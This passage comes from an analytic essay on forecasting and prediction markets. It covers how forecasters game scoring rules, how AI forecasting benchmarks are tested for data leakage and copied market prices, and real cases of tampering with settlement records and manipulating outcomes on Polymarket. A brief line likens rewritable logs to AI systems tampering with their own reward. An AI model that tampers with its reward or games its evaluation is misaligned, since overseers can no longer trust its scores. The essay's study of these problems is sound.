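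Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on twin models in which they had planted leakage. The methods detected and located the leakage, gave higher estimates when more had been planted, and detected none in a clean twin. Among leading commercial and open models, they found one case with the expected jump at the cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five others that the usual check would have flagged, although their methods can miss small amounts.

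### Easy questions and copied forecasts

Murphy's uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so a forecaster who may choose her questions can lower her loss by picking those with nearly certain answers. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove which questions she should skip if she wants to protect her average loss. The informed forecaster's average of 0.09 equals $0.1 \times 0.9$, so she should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly. Since 0.09 is also $0.3^2$, any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 will raise her average whatever the outcome.

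Some platforms therefore subtract the crowd's loss from the forecaster's, so that easy questions improve her score little. But if the platform adds up these differences, or counts a skipped question as zero, she can improve her score by copying the crowd's forecast. Suppose one person says 0.2 and another 0.6. If the event happens, their average loss is 0.40, while someone who states their mean, 0.4, has a loss of 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the losses are 0.20 and 0.16. Either way, the copier's loss is 0.04 lower than the average, even if she knows nothing about the question. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom was then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the site's top 100 within months by entering the community median on every question.

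AI systems can also copy forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, so a model with a search tool may find the market's price and repeat it. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes claims of matching human forecasters circular, and they propose measuring how much a system adds to the crowd's forecast. Developers using that measure could openly give the system the price.

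### Contest rules that reward a false report

A contest can use a proper scoring rule for each question and still give people a reason to misstate their beliefs, usually because it awards a prize for the top few places. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster, who knows the true distribution behind every answer, competes against 30 others. If she reports honestly, she finishes in the top three 13.5 percent of the time. An average entrant would finish there about 10 percent of the time by luck alone, so skill makes little difference over five questions. Distorting her forecast on one question raises her chance to 16.2 percent, and distorting two raises it to 17.3 percent.

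The same thing can happen unintentionally when researchers rank many AI models. Many questions about 2025 depended on who would win the 2024 US presidential election. A model that treated one result as certain would have done very well or very badly on all of them together. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top model in such a ranking may be there because of an overconfident guess that happened to be right.

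Sometimes the scoring rule itself is improper. Good Judgment Open uses Brier loss, but in 2021 it averaged the loss over the days a question was open, and this changed the incentives. Suppose a question has a 10 percent chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. If "yes" comes, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the entire score. If it doesn't, those weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who will state 0 from the third week on therefore chooses her first forecast $p$ to minimise

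$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\, p^2$$

The minimum is at $p = 0.74$, so someone who believes the chance is 10 percent does best by stating 74 percent. Sempere and Lawsen propose weighting each day by the question's full planned duration, even if the question ends early. Good Judgment told them it already knew of the problem and that its Superforecasters use a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

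A forecaster can make any of these gains without falsifying the record or changing the event. The score is correct under the contest's rules, but the reported forecasts are less useful than honest ones.

### How well AI systems forecast now

The most trustworthy results come from questions that were still open when the AI systems answered. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team drawn from the ten highest-ranked bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 such questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a scale where 0 means equal accuracy and negative values mean the humans were more accurate, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The 2026 interval includes 0, so the result doesn't show which team was more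 accurate, although nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, also uses open questions. Epoch AI describes them as a mixture of questions from prediction markets and questions generated from databases. In July 2026 the institute reported its result under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the result, since the Superforecasters are its own, but the objection is sound because later AI systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting for the test two years earlier.

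Market prices are a harder baseline because they move with the news. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. On market questions, 442 of them did worse than the price they had received with the question, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastGym points the same way. Its models never saw the market price, and all read the same recorded search results:

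| Forecaster | Brier loss with search results | Brier loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |

These are the last forecasts before each event, on 144 questions. Over all forecast dates, every model's gap to the market was statistically significant. Tao and colleagues applied Murphy's split and found that the models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution, so the models mostly lacked information. On standard sports bets they came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the gap came from questions about subjects such as album sales and review scores, where the search results often lacked the deciding fact. When Gemini saw the market's price, its loss fell by 0.018 but stayed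 0.010 above the market's, so it would have done better to copy the price.

*FORECAST-DOJO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 past events and also found that all 12 models predicted less accurately than the market. The best model had a loss of 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market, but these figures aren't comparable with those above because most of the events had several possible outcomes. A leak in the replay would have helped the models, which makes the finding that they trailed the market more convincing.

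On 5 September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winner in less than 150 hours.

The cup result and the ForecastGym result are compatible because they involve different opponents. The cup's winner had to beat other contestants, who are not necessarily the world's best. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how uneven the field is. In the spring 2026 cup, a Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. A market price combines the judgement of many traders with money at stake, so a system can beat nearly all individuals and still lose to it.

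The systems differed too. ForecastGym tested general-purpose models with a simple procedure and a fixed set of search results, while the cup was open to systems built for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts plain models about six months behind specialised ones. A specialised system can keep searching for the fact missing from ForecastGym's results. The cup also rewarded entrants whose forecasts were close to the answer for the longest time, which suits a program that can update its forecasts constantly.

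Luck and selection also affect results. Every cup has a winner, whereas ForecastGym reports results for every model it tested. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by an author who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares cup wins to exhibition results. The same caution applies to trading profits. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. This is strong evidence that someone can beat the market at times, but the case came to attention because it went so well.

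### Training a model on different scoring rules

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best answer, the forecaster's true belief, so one might expect them to be interchangeable as training signals. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions from past news, each copy with a different rule. For every question the model wrote eight answers, and the training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. The results on 965 other questions were:

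| Rule used in training | Brier loss | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The last column gives the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. The first beta rule puts extra weight on errors at low probabilities, and the second puts it on errors at probabilities near 0.5. All five rules helped. For four of them, calibration error fell by about half or more while ranking improved only a little, which suggests that much of the gain was better calibration.

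The scoring rules push the model towards the same ideal but penalise its errors differently, and 200 training steps aren't enough to reach that ideal. Turtel and colleagues estimate that training on Brier loss added the most information and that training on the logarithmic score reduced random scatter between forecasts the most. They trained most versions only once, so small differences may be chance. The contrast in information and scatter remained when they repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds.

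Training also creates a risk of leakage. A model trained on a question about who won an election also learns something about who won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues therefore want test questions to come from a later period than all the training questions.

### What a claim of improvement needs

Forecasts have to be recorded before the event, somewhere the forecaster can't revise them. If a developer can't wait for the outcomes, frozen search results like ForecastGym's are the next best option, provided the model was released before the questions opened. A stated training cutoff is a weaker guarantee, because developers sometimes add later data.

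The list of questions also has to be fixed in advance, and every question has to count. Sempere and Lawsen suggest entering the community median wherever a forecaster gives no answer, so that skipping hard questions no longer gives an advantage. To see how much the forecaster added, compare their score with the scores that the base rate and the market price at the time of the forecast would have earned on the same questions. Whoever publishes the comparison should say how many systems they tried. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market, about 13 of them would still appear better in a test with a 2.5 percent false positive rate.

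Finally, the result has to hold on new questions, preferably from a period when outcomes don't depend on the same election or war. Collecting enough questions can take a long time. If the true gap between Metaculus's bots and professionals were −1.25, and scores varied as much as they did in spring, it would take about 830 questions for the confidence interval to exclude zero, more than eight times the 99 used to compare the two teams.

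A forecaster who opens the sluice or edits the gauge log can meet all these conditions, so the town still needs to repeat the measurements and make the no-influence comparison.

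## Corrupting the record that settles a prediction

In the river towns, the record passes from a gauge to a log and then to a clerk. Prediction markets often rely on a longer chain. An instrument or witness observes the event, an organisation or reporter publishes the observation, and if traders can't agree on what it means, a judge decides who gets paid. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Polymarket contracts led to trouble at each of these steps, although more has been proven in some cases than in others.

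### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled them using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the French weather service, Météo-France. On the evening of 6 April the reading rose by 4°C in 12 minutes and dropped five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall when the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike became the highest reading of its day.

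On both days somebody had bet on such an outcome when the market odds implied it was almost impossible. CzechCrunch's *Sázkaři na Polymarketu zřejmě vzali fén a zmanipulovali pařížský teploměr*, which summarises the Financial Times, gives the odds and the 6 April bets below. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) gives the 15 April stake and profit.

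| Date | Bet on the day's high | Stake | Market's probability | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 21°C | Under $30 | 0.2% | $13,990 |
| 6 April | Above 18°C | Not reported | Not reported | $2,254 |
| 15 April | Not 18°C | $119 | 0.5% | $21,398 |

Reports differ on some details. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, put the first spike at 22°C. Euronews (2026) dates the second spike to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched sensors.

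The evidence that someone tampered with the sensor is strong but circumstantial. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the second spike, and a meteorologist quoted by Clubic said the same of the first. Humidity at the airport fell sharply during the second spike. Heating air from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so a heat source next to the sensor would cause such a drop. A gust of warm, dry air would too, but nearby stations would probably have recorded it.

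The betting also looks suspicious. NPR reports that the winning stake on 15 April was 20 times the trader's usual one, and that the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. One win at odds of 200 to 1 proves little, because a platform with thousands of contracts will regularly pay out on some long shots, but two such wins in nine days, both from spikes at the same sensor, are much harder to attribute to luck.

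Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data, but it has not said publicly what the findings are. Access would have been easy. Clubic describes a one-metre fence beside a public road, with no camera pointed at the station. The battery-powered hair dryer mentioned in most of the coverage is a guess from online forums, which Euronews calls an unverified rumour. Nobody has publicly established whether anyone heated the sensor, who did it, or whether that person was connected to the winning accounts.

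The case has since moved from the airport police to Paris prosecutors. iGaming Capital (2026) quotes the French gambling regulator, ANJ, as saying that the prosecutors' cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. The regulator wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". No arrest or charge seems to have been publicly reported by early October 2026. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) announced that the regulator had ordered internet providers on 16 July to block Polymarket's website, mainly because it considers the service illegal gambling. Polymarket (2026) replied that it would challenge the order in court.

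A false record also distorts the scores of honest forecasters, as the jammed river gauge did. A study that tests AI systems on settled Polymarket questions, as ForecastGym did, would have the same error in its scores if it included a contract settled by a false record.

### What the bet was about

Insurance Journal describes the 15 April bet as one on the highest temperature "recorded" that day. As with the gauge log contract, heating the sensor would therefore count as outcome steering under the bet's wording, but as tampering for anyone who wanted to know how warm Paris was.

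Heating a thermometer, unlike editing a file, leaves an accurate record of what the instrument measured. If someone held a heat source to the sensor, the thermometer correctly measured the air touching it at 21.9°C, and the data reached Polymarket unaltered. A technician who tested the instrument's accuracy or searched the log for edits would find nothing wrong. The reading was misleading because the air in one small shelter did not represent the air over the airport, and detecting that requires a second thermometer some distance away.

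Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who was among the first to report the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's data for take-offs and landings. His company certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when measured conditions pass a threshold. These policies have the same weakness as the Polymarket contract, because the payout depends on a measurement while the customer wants protection from the weather.

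Polymarket could have avoided part of the ambiguity by defining the event as the temperature of the surrounding air and treating the sensor's reading as evidence of it. Traders could then have contested a reading that no other station supported. But contracts use the literal wording because everyone can look up the number and nobody has to argue about what it means.

### An edit to the map of Myrnohrad

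The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket has often used it to settle bets on whether Russia has taken a town. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that on 15 November 2025, traders had $1.3 million in a market on the town of Myrnohrad, and the least likely outcome offered a profit of up to 33,000 percent. At that rate, a bet paying one dollar cost as little as about 0.3 cents.

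Shortly before the market settled, someone edited the map to show Russian control of a key intersection, although Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town. Polymarket paid the winners, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" and apologised for it, but did not mention betting. A day later, ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and one unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. ISW did not respond to the outlet's questions. The evidence therefore establishes that the false edit was made, but not who made it or whether they did it for profit.

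Even the timing of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the advance on the map to just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, while ISW places the edit more than half a day later, during the following night in US Eastern time. A public history of the map's changes would show when the edit was made.

ISW has since begun to post a note on the map when its team starts editing, warning that the map is not yet the institute's assessment for the day, and a second note when the changes are final. This gives markets a clear time to read the map. But the team adds the notes itself, and someone secretly editing the map at night has no reason to add one, so a false advance could appear while the map is still marked final. A market would be safer if it saved a copy when the final note went up, or waited to see whether the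 next day's final map agreed.

ISW never agreed to this role. According to Responsible Statecraft, it told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. Its procedures were good enough for the soldiers and politicians among its readers, because it removed the edit before the next day's work began, but the market had already paid out by then.

### Pressure on a reporter

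On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, an explosion shook the Israeli town of Beit Shemesh. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how gamblers targeted him over his short report for The Times of Israel, in which he wrote that a missile had struck open ground and hurt nobody. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the contract's rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Those who had bet "no" would therefore win if only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

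The first emails to Fabian were polite requests to correct the report. He answered that the footage showed hundreds of kilograms of explosives going off, which a fragment would not normally cause. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to promise a correction. An acquaintance of another journalist admitted placing bets and offered that journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. By the weekend, a man calling himself Haim was sending Fabian death threats with countdowns. He cited details about Fabian's family and claimed the report would cost his group $900,000.

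Fabian went to the police. The threats frightened him enough that he at least considered revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he stood by it. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The details come mainly from Fabian, although he published the messages and Polymarket did not dispute them.

The attempt failed, so the record didn't change. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that the incentive will remain because, with $14 million depending on a 150-word post, some traders will find it cheaper to threaten the author than to accept a loss. A bribe would leave fewer traces than a threat, and Fabian worries that other journalists might accept one.

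### Votes on disputed contracts

When traders dispute a result, Polymarket usually leaves the decision to UMA, a service whose token holders vote on the answer. Anyone can buy tokens, holding more tokens gives a voter more votes, and most voters are anonymous. UMA fines those who vote with the minority, which gives voters a reason to side with the majority they expect, though UMA says it pushes them towards the correct answer. A voter who believes "no" but expects most tokens to go to "yes" protects her money by voting "yes".

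In 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared a year of UMA votes with trading records and linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the contract in question. UMA does not forbid voters from having such a stake. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes.

These figures show how often voters could have profited from a false verdict, and they may be too low, since a voter can trade through an account that nobody has linked to her. They don't show how often voters with bets changed a result. A voter with 1 percent of the tokens and a large bet has a motive to vote falsely, but she has little power over the result unless the other votes are evenly split.

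Polymarket replied that only 0.2 percent of its contracts go to a vote and that UMA's framework is transparent and spreads authority instead of giving it to one decision maker. The concentration of votes weakens the claim that authority is spread out. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost money. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and promised improvements.

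Many disputes are about what a question means. In those cases an unpopular verdict doesn't prove tampering, which would require judges to record an answer they knew to be wrong. One trader lost $567 on whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire. Israel had reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87 percent of the votes were for treating it as covering Hezbollah, but reasonable people could read the rules either way.

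A voter known as Scout defended betting on the disputes he helped to decide. He told the Journal that voters without a stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while he had a financial reason to find the right answer. His argument works for a trader who studies the evidence, bets on the likelier side and can't affect the verdict. But a voter who has bet gains from a verdict for his side whether or not it is true, and the more tokens he controls, the less his winning depends on being right. Scout sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a pool that cast 8 percent of the votes in recent disputes. The pool dismissed him in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

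### Signs of a false record

Disagreement between independent sources is the most useful sign of tampering. In Paris, one sensor recorded a spike that neighbouring sensors did not. Traders also suspected tampering when an ISW map of 29 October 2025 showed a railway in Kupiansk in Russian hands just before a market settled, while two rival maps did not. But disagreement between war maps is weaker evidence. Responsible Statecraft notes that nobody can locate a front line precisely in the middle of a battle, so honest mapmakers will often disagree.

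Another sign of tampering is a brief anomaly that decides the outcome shortly before the deadline. The second Paris spike came at about 21:30, when the day's high should already have been set, and the false advance on Myrnohrad lasted less than a day. Contracts on a daily maximum are especially vulnerable because a single reading decides them, whereas twenty minutes of readings 5 degrees too high would raise the day's average by only 0.07 degrees.

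Tampering pays best when the true outcome is nearly certain, because contracts on the opposite outcome then cost very little. In Paris and Myrnohrad, the winning outcomes had been trading below 1 percent. The trader who staked $119 in April would have broken even on average by succeeding about once in 180 attempts, leaving aside the risk of prosecution. A platform that looks for tampering should therefore start with long shots that win at the last minute. Random checks would be a poor substitute. A sample of 59 days from a year of Paris contracts, the number worked out earlier for catching a 5 percent share of false records, would have had only a 30 percent chance of including at least one of the two April days.

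Whether a correction is tampering depends on whether it moves the record towards the independent evidence or away from it. ISW's later correction pointed to an earlier falsehood, but the correction that the people who threatened Fabian asked for would itself have been tampering.

Errors can also have innocent causes. Members of Infoclimat, the weather forum that flagged the first Paris spike, initially suspected a faulty sensor or an evening storm. They changed their minds when a second spike followed nine days later.

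### What the safeguards cost and miss

Using several sources makes tampering harder. If Polymarket had used the median of three stations, someone with a heat source would have had to reach two of them on the same evening. Instead, it moved the Paris contract to the sensor at Le Bourget airport. CzechCrunch describes that site as better protected, but Clubic quotes the market analyst Aakash Gupta's objection that one exposed data point has replaced another. Using more sources also leads to more disagreement between them, even without tampering. Nearby stations can differ by a degree, which is enough to change who wins, so the contract has to say in advance how to combine their readings. For questions without a numerical answer, conflicting sources lead to more disputes and more work for the judges.

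The benefit also depends on the sources failing independently. Suppose each of three stations is wrong on 1 percent of days. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on the same day about 0.03 percent of the time. If a shared fault makes all three wrong on 0.1 percent of days, the combined record is false at least three times as often.

Waiting before a record becomes final would have prevented the Myrnohrad payout, since ISW removed the edit by the next morning. Even locking up all of the $14 million in the missile market for an extra week would have cost only about $13,000 in lost interest at 5 percent a year. A more serious problem is that a delay gives people more time to put pressure on a source. Fabian was still receiving messages on 16 March, six days after the explosion. A short delay also misses falsehoods that nobody has recognised yet. Observers flagged the first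 Paris spike that same evening, but most of them didn't suspect tampering until the second.

Judges without a stake have no betting motive for a false verdict, though they can still reach one if they rely on a false map. Somebody also has to pay them, and, as Scout points out, people with nothing at risk may do careless work. A fee that depends on the quality of their reasoning could help, but then someone has to assess the reasoning. Most other platforms, including Kalshi, decide disputes themselves. This puts a known company in charge, but one with its own reputation and customers to protect. Polymarket handed disputes to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with the US regulator of derivatives markets, and the Journal reports that having independent token holders vote strengthened its claim to be outside US jurisdiction. A ban on betting by voters would be hard to enforce while both voters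 and traders can remain anonymous.

Logs of every change help investigators. A public history of ISW's map would show when the edit appeared and which account made it. Polymarket's trades are already on a public ledger, which is how outsiders found the Paris bets within days. But the ledger doesn't name the people behind the accounts. BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes how investigators identified an account holder in a different kind of case. Prosecutors accuse a Google engineer of using confidential search data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. An outside observer noticed that his account had won 22 of 23 predictions, and the FBI identified him by following his cryptocurrency payments. AP's *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data To Make $1.2 Million* (2026) quotes Polymarket as saying of the case that "bad actors leave footprints".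 The engineer is accused of misusing true information, so the record was never in doubt.

Following such traces takes months and requires police powers, which is hardly worthwhile for most contracts. Logs are also useless against someone who can rewrite them, and the same problem arises with AI systems that tamper with their own reward. A log of the airport sensor would contain no edit to find, because the instrument was working and the reading was genuine.

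A falsehood that all the sources share defeats all these safeguards. One of the people pressing Fabian complained that an Indian news site, The Economic Times, was already quoting his report. If he had given in, outlets that relied on him might have copied the change, and a platform that counted articles would have treated the copies as independent confirmation. Reporters who never read each other can still share an error if they all depend on the same military spokesman. Waiting doesn't help when nobody knows a correction is needed. Honest judges would read the same articles, and the logs would show ordinary updates. The remaining protection is evidence that reached the public by another path, such as the footage of an explosion too large for a fragment to have caused. Someone has to find such evidence and check that it is genuine, which may be worth the effort for a $14 million contract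 but rarely is for a bet on tomorrow's temperature.

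## Acting on the world so that a prediction comes true

A trader who has bet on an event earns more if it happens, and sometimes she can make it happen. If she opens the sluice and the river floods, the contract pays the right people, but the river flooded because somebody had money on it. (A forecast can also change the outcome simply because people hear it, but this trader has to do something more.)

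### When it pays to interfere

Suppose a trader holds $n$ contracts that each pay 1 dollar if the event occurs. An action that raises the event's probability by $d$ adds $n \times d$ dollars to her expected payout. If the action costs her $c$, counting money, effort and the risk of punishment, she gains by acting whenever

$$n \times d > c$$

A trader who holds 10,000 flood contracts and could raise the chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.9 would expect to gain $6,000, so a $500 bribe to the sluice keeper would be profitable. The price she paid for the contracts doesn't affect this, because she has already spent that money. The price does matter if she plans the flood before she buys. At 30 cents per contract she expects to make 60 cents on each, before the bribe, and at 90 cents she expects to make nothing. Other traders who suspect a plot can therefore make it unprofitable to buy in by bidding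 up the price, but they can't remove the incentive of someone who already holds the contracts.

The same condition applies to tampering if $d$ is the increase in the probability that the record shows a flood. A trader who could either open the sluice or edit the gauge log would compare the costs of the two.

A forecaster paid according to Brier loss gains by making the outcome more certain in either direction, unlike a contract holder, who gains only by pushing towards the outcome she bet on.

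Making a prediction come true sometimes takes almost no effort. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by saying "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Reading out a short list is enough to ensure that the words on it count as spoken, so anyone in that position who held even a few contracts would satisfy the condition. The case is not evidence that Armstrong had bet on the words or profited from them.

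The size of the market limits the danger, because nobody can win more than the other traders have staked. An $84,000 market can make it worthwhile to read out a list, but it is unlikely to make it worthwhile to delay a major product.

### Rewards for people who can affect the outcome

Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, note that the US Congress stopped a planned market on terrorist attacks because it feared the market would give terrorists another reason to attack. Companies that let employees bet on whether a project will finish on time have a milder version of the problem, because an employee who has bet on a delay may work more slowly.

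Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo (2009) looked for payment rules under which no forecaster ever gains by making the outcome worse for the person who pays. In their model, several forecasters report in turn and may also act to change the probabilities. They proved that such rules exist but are expensive. According to Di and colleagues' summary, the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

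The river shows how such a rule can work. Suppose the town adds a fixed penalty $b$ to the forecaster's Brier loss whenever the river floods. If she honestly states $q$, her expected loss is

$$q(1-q) + bq$$

The penalty doesn't depend on what she states, so she still does best by reporting honestly. Her expected loss rises with $q$ at a rate of $1 - 2q + b$, which is never negative if $b$ is at least 1. With $b = 1$, raising the chance of a flood from 0.3 to 0.9 increases her expected loss from 0.51 to 0.99, whereas without the penalty it would have reduced her loss from 0.21 to 0.09. She can still gain by preventing floods, which the town would welcome, but her score would then reflect her use of the sluice as well as her knowledge of rain.

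The town needs a separate penalty for each forecaster who could reach the sluice, or an equal bonus on dry days if it has to pay her to take part. The total therefore grows with the number of forecasters. But in a market based on a scoring rule, the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last predictions, because the scores in between cancel.

In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (2007), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen took the market as given and calculated how much traders inside a firm would manipulate the outcome in equilibrium, and how this would affect the price. If traders anticipate the manipulation, the price can correctly predict a project delay that would not have happened without the market. A manager who wanted to know how the project was going would learn little from that price.

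Di and colleagues examined whether the ordinary costs and rewards of work can keep employees honest. In their model, Alice and Bob spend $T$ weeks on a project, and each week both decide whether to work hard and what probability of success to report in the market. The market pays them by the quadratic rule, which is Brier's. If Alice works hard for $H_A$ weeks and Bob for $H_B$, and $\nu$ is Alice's share of the influence, the project succeeds with probability

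$$\frac{\nu H_A + (1-\nu) H_B}{T}$$

Each week of hard work also brings an immediate payoff outside the market, equal to the employer's reward minus the effort. If this payoff lies within a suitable range, both employees report honestly and work as they would have without the market, working hard if the payoff is positive and loafing if it is negative. If it is zero, they may loaf and misreport. Di and colleagues prove the result for two rounds and then for four, and it holds whatever the market's initial price.

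The inequality above helps explain the result. In a ten-week project with equal influence, one week of Alice's work changes the chance of success by 5 percentage points. If she holds 1,000 contracts on failure, loafing for a week earns her $50. She would loaf for $50 if she were otherwise indifferent, but not if she would lose $200 of pay. Deterring loafing is easier in the model than in practice, because the model's employer notices and rewards effort at once, and each employee assumes that the other doesn't plan ahead.

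A firm could also limit how many contracts each employee may hold. Di and colleagues mention a 2014 proposal of this kind by Huang and Shoham but warn that such limits can prevent traders from revealing everything they know.

### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin bet

In 2019, Di and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown in practice that voters would change their votes to win a bet. There is now considerable evidence of similar behaviour in contracts on asset prices. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays 1 dollar if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. Earlier research had mostly looked at attempts to distort a market's odds, but here traders can move the price they are betting on. Someone who has bet on "up" can buy Bitcoin just before the window closes.

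Bitcoin's price typically moved by only 0.066 percent in five minutes, so a small push in the last seconds could decide many bets. That may make pushing the price worthwhile even though far more money is traded in Bitcoin than in the bets. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 of the one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

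Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026. Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance in the eight weeks after the launch with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any contracts of this type. They measured the gap between purchases and sales in each ten-second interval. In the earlier period, the gap in the last ten seconds of a window was similar to the gap in the rest of the window. After the launch, the gap at the close, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50 percent larger than before.

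Something else could have changed Binance trading over those months, so Dai and colleagues also compared windows within the later period. In about 6 percent of windows, Polymarket's odds were between 40 and 60 percent ten seconds before the close, so a small price move could still decide the result. In these windows the late jump in trading was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

After the close, prices also reversed about a tenth of their move from the last ten seconds within the next ten, and about a quarter in the near-even windows. If traders had been reacting to news, the price should have stayed at its new level. Prices had shown no such reversal before the launch. Most of the move persisted even in the near-even windows, so the pushes were probably mixed with ordinary trading.

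To see whether pushing worked, Dai and colleagues divided the trading gap in each window's last ten seconds by the window's typical ten-second gap. They classified the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. The gap there was at least 16 times the typical one. These windows were more often at night or on a weekend, when it takes less money to move the price. The table shows how often the less likely side won:

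| Favourite's chance ten seconds before the close | Underdog's wins in normal windows | Underdog's wins when a large push backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

The last row contains 304 windows with a push against the favourite, so about 104 nearly certain bets were overturned in eight weeks.

The figures show that large late trades decide results, but not why people made them. Sudden bad news would also cause heavy selling and overturn a bet on "up". The cut-off is a convention, and it would have classified a tenth of windows as manipulated even if nobody had manipulated anything. The case for deliberate pushing therefore depends more on the timing of the launch, the concentration in undecided windows and the reversals.

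### Who gained, and whether it was hedging

Polymarket's trades are public, so Dai and colleagues could calculate each account's profit before fees. They classified an account as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. They put market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, in a separate group.

| Group | Accounts | Profit in manipulated windows | Profit in normal windows |
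|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
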